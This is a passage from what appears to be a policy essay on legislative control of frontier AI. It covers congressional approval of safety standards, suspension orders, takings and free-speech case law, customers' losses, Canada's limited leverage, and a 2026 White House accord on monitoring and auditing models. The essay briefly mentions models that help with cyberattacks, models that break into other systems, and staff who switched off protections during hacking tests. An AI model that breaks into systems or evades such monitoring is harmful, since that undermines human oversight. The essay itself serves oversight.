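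The joint resolution in the 2025 bill suggests a way to keep legislators involved. The agency would propose a standard, such as a limit on how much help a model may give with a cyberattack, and publish the evidence behind it. Congress would have to approve the standard before it took effect and again every two years. Members would then vote on how much risk the public should accept, which they can reasonably judge, and specialists would decide whether a particular model met the standard. If Congress missed a renewal, the old standard should stay in force for a few months, because a crowded calendar could otherwise end the testing of every model at once.

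This would work alongside the vote on suspensions. The agency's standard would catch the dangers that testers knew how to look for, and a suspension order would deal with any they missed.

### What the owners could claim

A company that loses its main product for a month or more will probably ask for compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts have usually distinguished ordering a business to stop from taking it over.

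The closest precedent for a suspension order may be *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942 the US government ordered non-essential gold mines to close so that miners would move to more useful wartime work. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court decided that the government owed them nothing, partly because it had never occupied or used the mines. By contrast, in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had to compensate the owner of a coal mine that it had seized to prevent a strike. A suspension order resembles the gold mine closures, but if the government ordered the company to hand over its servers and then ran the model itself, that would be more like the coal mine seizure.

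A suspension's short length would also weaken the company's claim. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A judge would instead weigh the owner's losses, its reasonable expectations and the kind of action the government had taken. Under that test, an order lasting 30 or 90 days would rarely be a taking, particularly if the company could end it by repairing the model.

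The 2025 bill's demand for weights and code also raises the issue of compensation for trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) concerned pesticide companies that had given trade secrets to a federal regulator. The Court treated the secrets as property. Companies could claim compensation if the government had broken a promise of confidentiality, but not if they had known the rules when they submitted the data. The statute should therefore specify who may see a model's weights and for what purpose. Congress should also fund strong security, because compensation would not undo the theft of weights from a government computer.

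Even if the Constitution does not require compensation, Congress could offer it. Paying for every suspension would reward companies for releasing dangerous systems, but without any compensation, officials would have little reason to consider the harm a mistaken order could do. Part V of Canada's *Emergencies Act* tries to address this second problem. A reasonable compromise would be to pay for direct losses if a court or the later inquiry found that the government lacked a sound basis for the order when it issued it. The government would owe nothing if it had acted on good evidence that later proved wrong.

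### Whether a model's answers are speech

American companies might also argue that a suspension violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech but still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at an early stage of the case that a chatbot's output was speech. Users may have a better claim than the company, since the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information.

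If the argument succeeded, it would damage votes on releases more than suspension orders. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. A government that requires such approval must decide quickly, and if it wants to refuse, it must go to court and prove its case. A release vote would do almost the opposite, because a model would stay off the market if Congress failed to act. Members could also vote against a model because they disliked its answers about politics, and nobody could prove otherwise.

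A suspension order is easier to defend because, in the combined version, it lasts only a short time, it depends on a written finding about a specific danger, and the company can challenge it in court on the first day. The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also helps the government. The justices assumed that free-speech rules applied to the law that could ban the app, but upheld it because Congress had acted over data security and not over what people posted. An order against a model that writes attack software would have a similar justification, provided officials did not base it on the views in the model's output.

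### Customers who lose a model

Customers would find it harder than the company to recover their losses. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. A hospital whose software stopped working during a suspension would probably be refused too. In Canada, it could apply to a minister for compensation under Part V if the cabinet had used emergency powers.

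Some customers may not know that they depend on the model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava points out that large companies do not always know when a supplier has switched on AI functions in its software. Businesses have begun asking suppliers for contract terms that let them stop an AI system that misbehaves. Those terms do not help when the government turns off the model, and under the AI Kill Switch Act officials would make that decision.

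A customer can prepare by keeping a second supplier and testing the switch in advance. Congress could also require the company to publish a list of products that use a frontier model. Officials would then know before issuing an order whether it would affect critical services such as emergency rooms or only minor uses such as holiday photos, and could exempt the users who would suffer most.

### What the government does not know or control

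Private ownership also leaves the government short of information. It has weapons specialists and secret intelligence that companies do not, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the government lacks the models, the most advanced testing methods and the developers' own experts. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a company would write its own safety report and decide what to remove from the public version to protect trade secrets. The Institute suggests giving a regulator the full version so that it can check what was removed. Legislators would need the same access before they could trust a report when voting.

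A government that buys AI has another reason to be less than neutral, since its military or tax office may depend on a model that another department wants to suspend. Officials could then hesitate to act, or could withdraw the model from the public but keep using it themselves. Keeping some access is sometimes reasonable, as when June's order eventually let selected agencies and companies use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems, but members of Congress should know about it. The written finding in the combined version could list every agency that would keep access and explain why the danger did not apply there.

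Foreign ownership limits a parliament's power even more. American companies own the frontier models that most Canadians use, and the weights are largely outside Canada. If Canada's Parliament had voted in June 2026 to restore Fable 5, Anthropic still could not have offered it to Canadians without breaking American law. Canadian patients and businesses lost the model because of an order from an official they could not vote out, and Congress would not have represented them in a confirmation vote either.

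The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the Canadian cabinet believes a model in California is helping criminals attack hospitals in Toronto, but the US government disagrees. The cabinet could order the company to block Canadian users, but the criminals could work from another country or use software that hides their location. Canadian hospitals would then lose the model's help without gaining much protection.

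To improve its position before an emergency, Canada could require any company selling a frontier model there to report serious incidents to Canadian officials, and could make government contracts depend on this. It could also seek an agreement with Washington under which each government would warn the other about a suspension and consider requests to exempt hospitals. A company might leave the Canadian market to avoid strict terms, but that is less likely if larger countries ask for the same ones. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a similar agreement between the United States and China on inspections and safety standards. That agreement would be far harder to negotiate and would cover many more of the leading models.

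### What the White House accord can replace

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee should make sure that problems get fixed.

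The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The signatories have since agreed to some deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that they would hire the auditors by the end of the year and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

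The accord's controls apply during training as well as after release, so they cover a period that a vote on releases would miss. The accord specifically asks companies to stop their models from breaking into other systems. An auditor examining OpenAI's monitoring in the spring of 2026 might have asked why staff had switched off protections during hacking tests. Companies can also start this work immediately, while Congress has spent months on bills that have not passed. Good auditors would leave records that a Secretary, judge or legislator could use later.

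But the auditors will work for the companies and report to their boards. Nothing in the accord lets an auditor stop a release or obliges a company to tell Congress what the auditor found. The accord does not bind developers that never signed, including those abroad, and a signatory can change its mind. Sanders's office argues that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken no meaningful steps to honour earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. The companies might reply that their models had not reached the point at which they had promised to pause. Without an outside body that can see the evidence and decide, the public cannot know who is right.

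Casar objected that letting companies choose their own level of risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The accord itself accepts that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Congress could start with the audits. A statute could require every frontier developer to have an audit and send the full results to the agency that tests models, and could require auditors to report a serious danger within days. The companies that signed the accord would have little ground to object to the audits, as they have already promised to pay for them.
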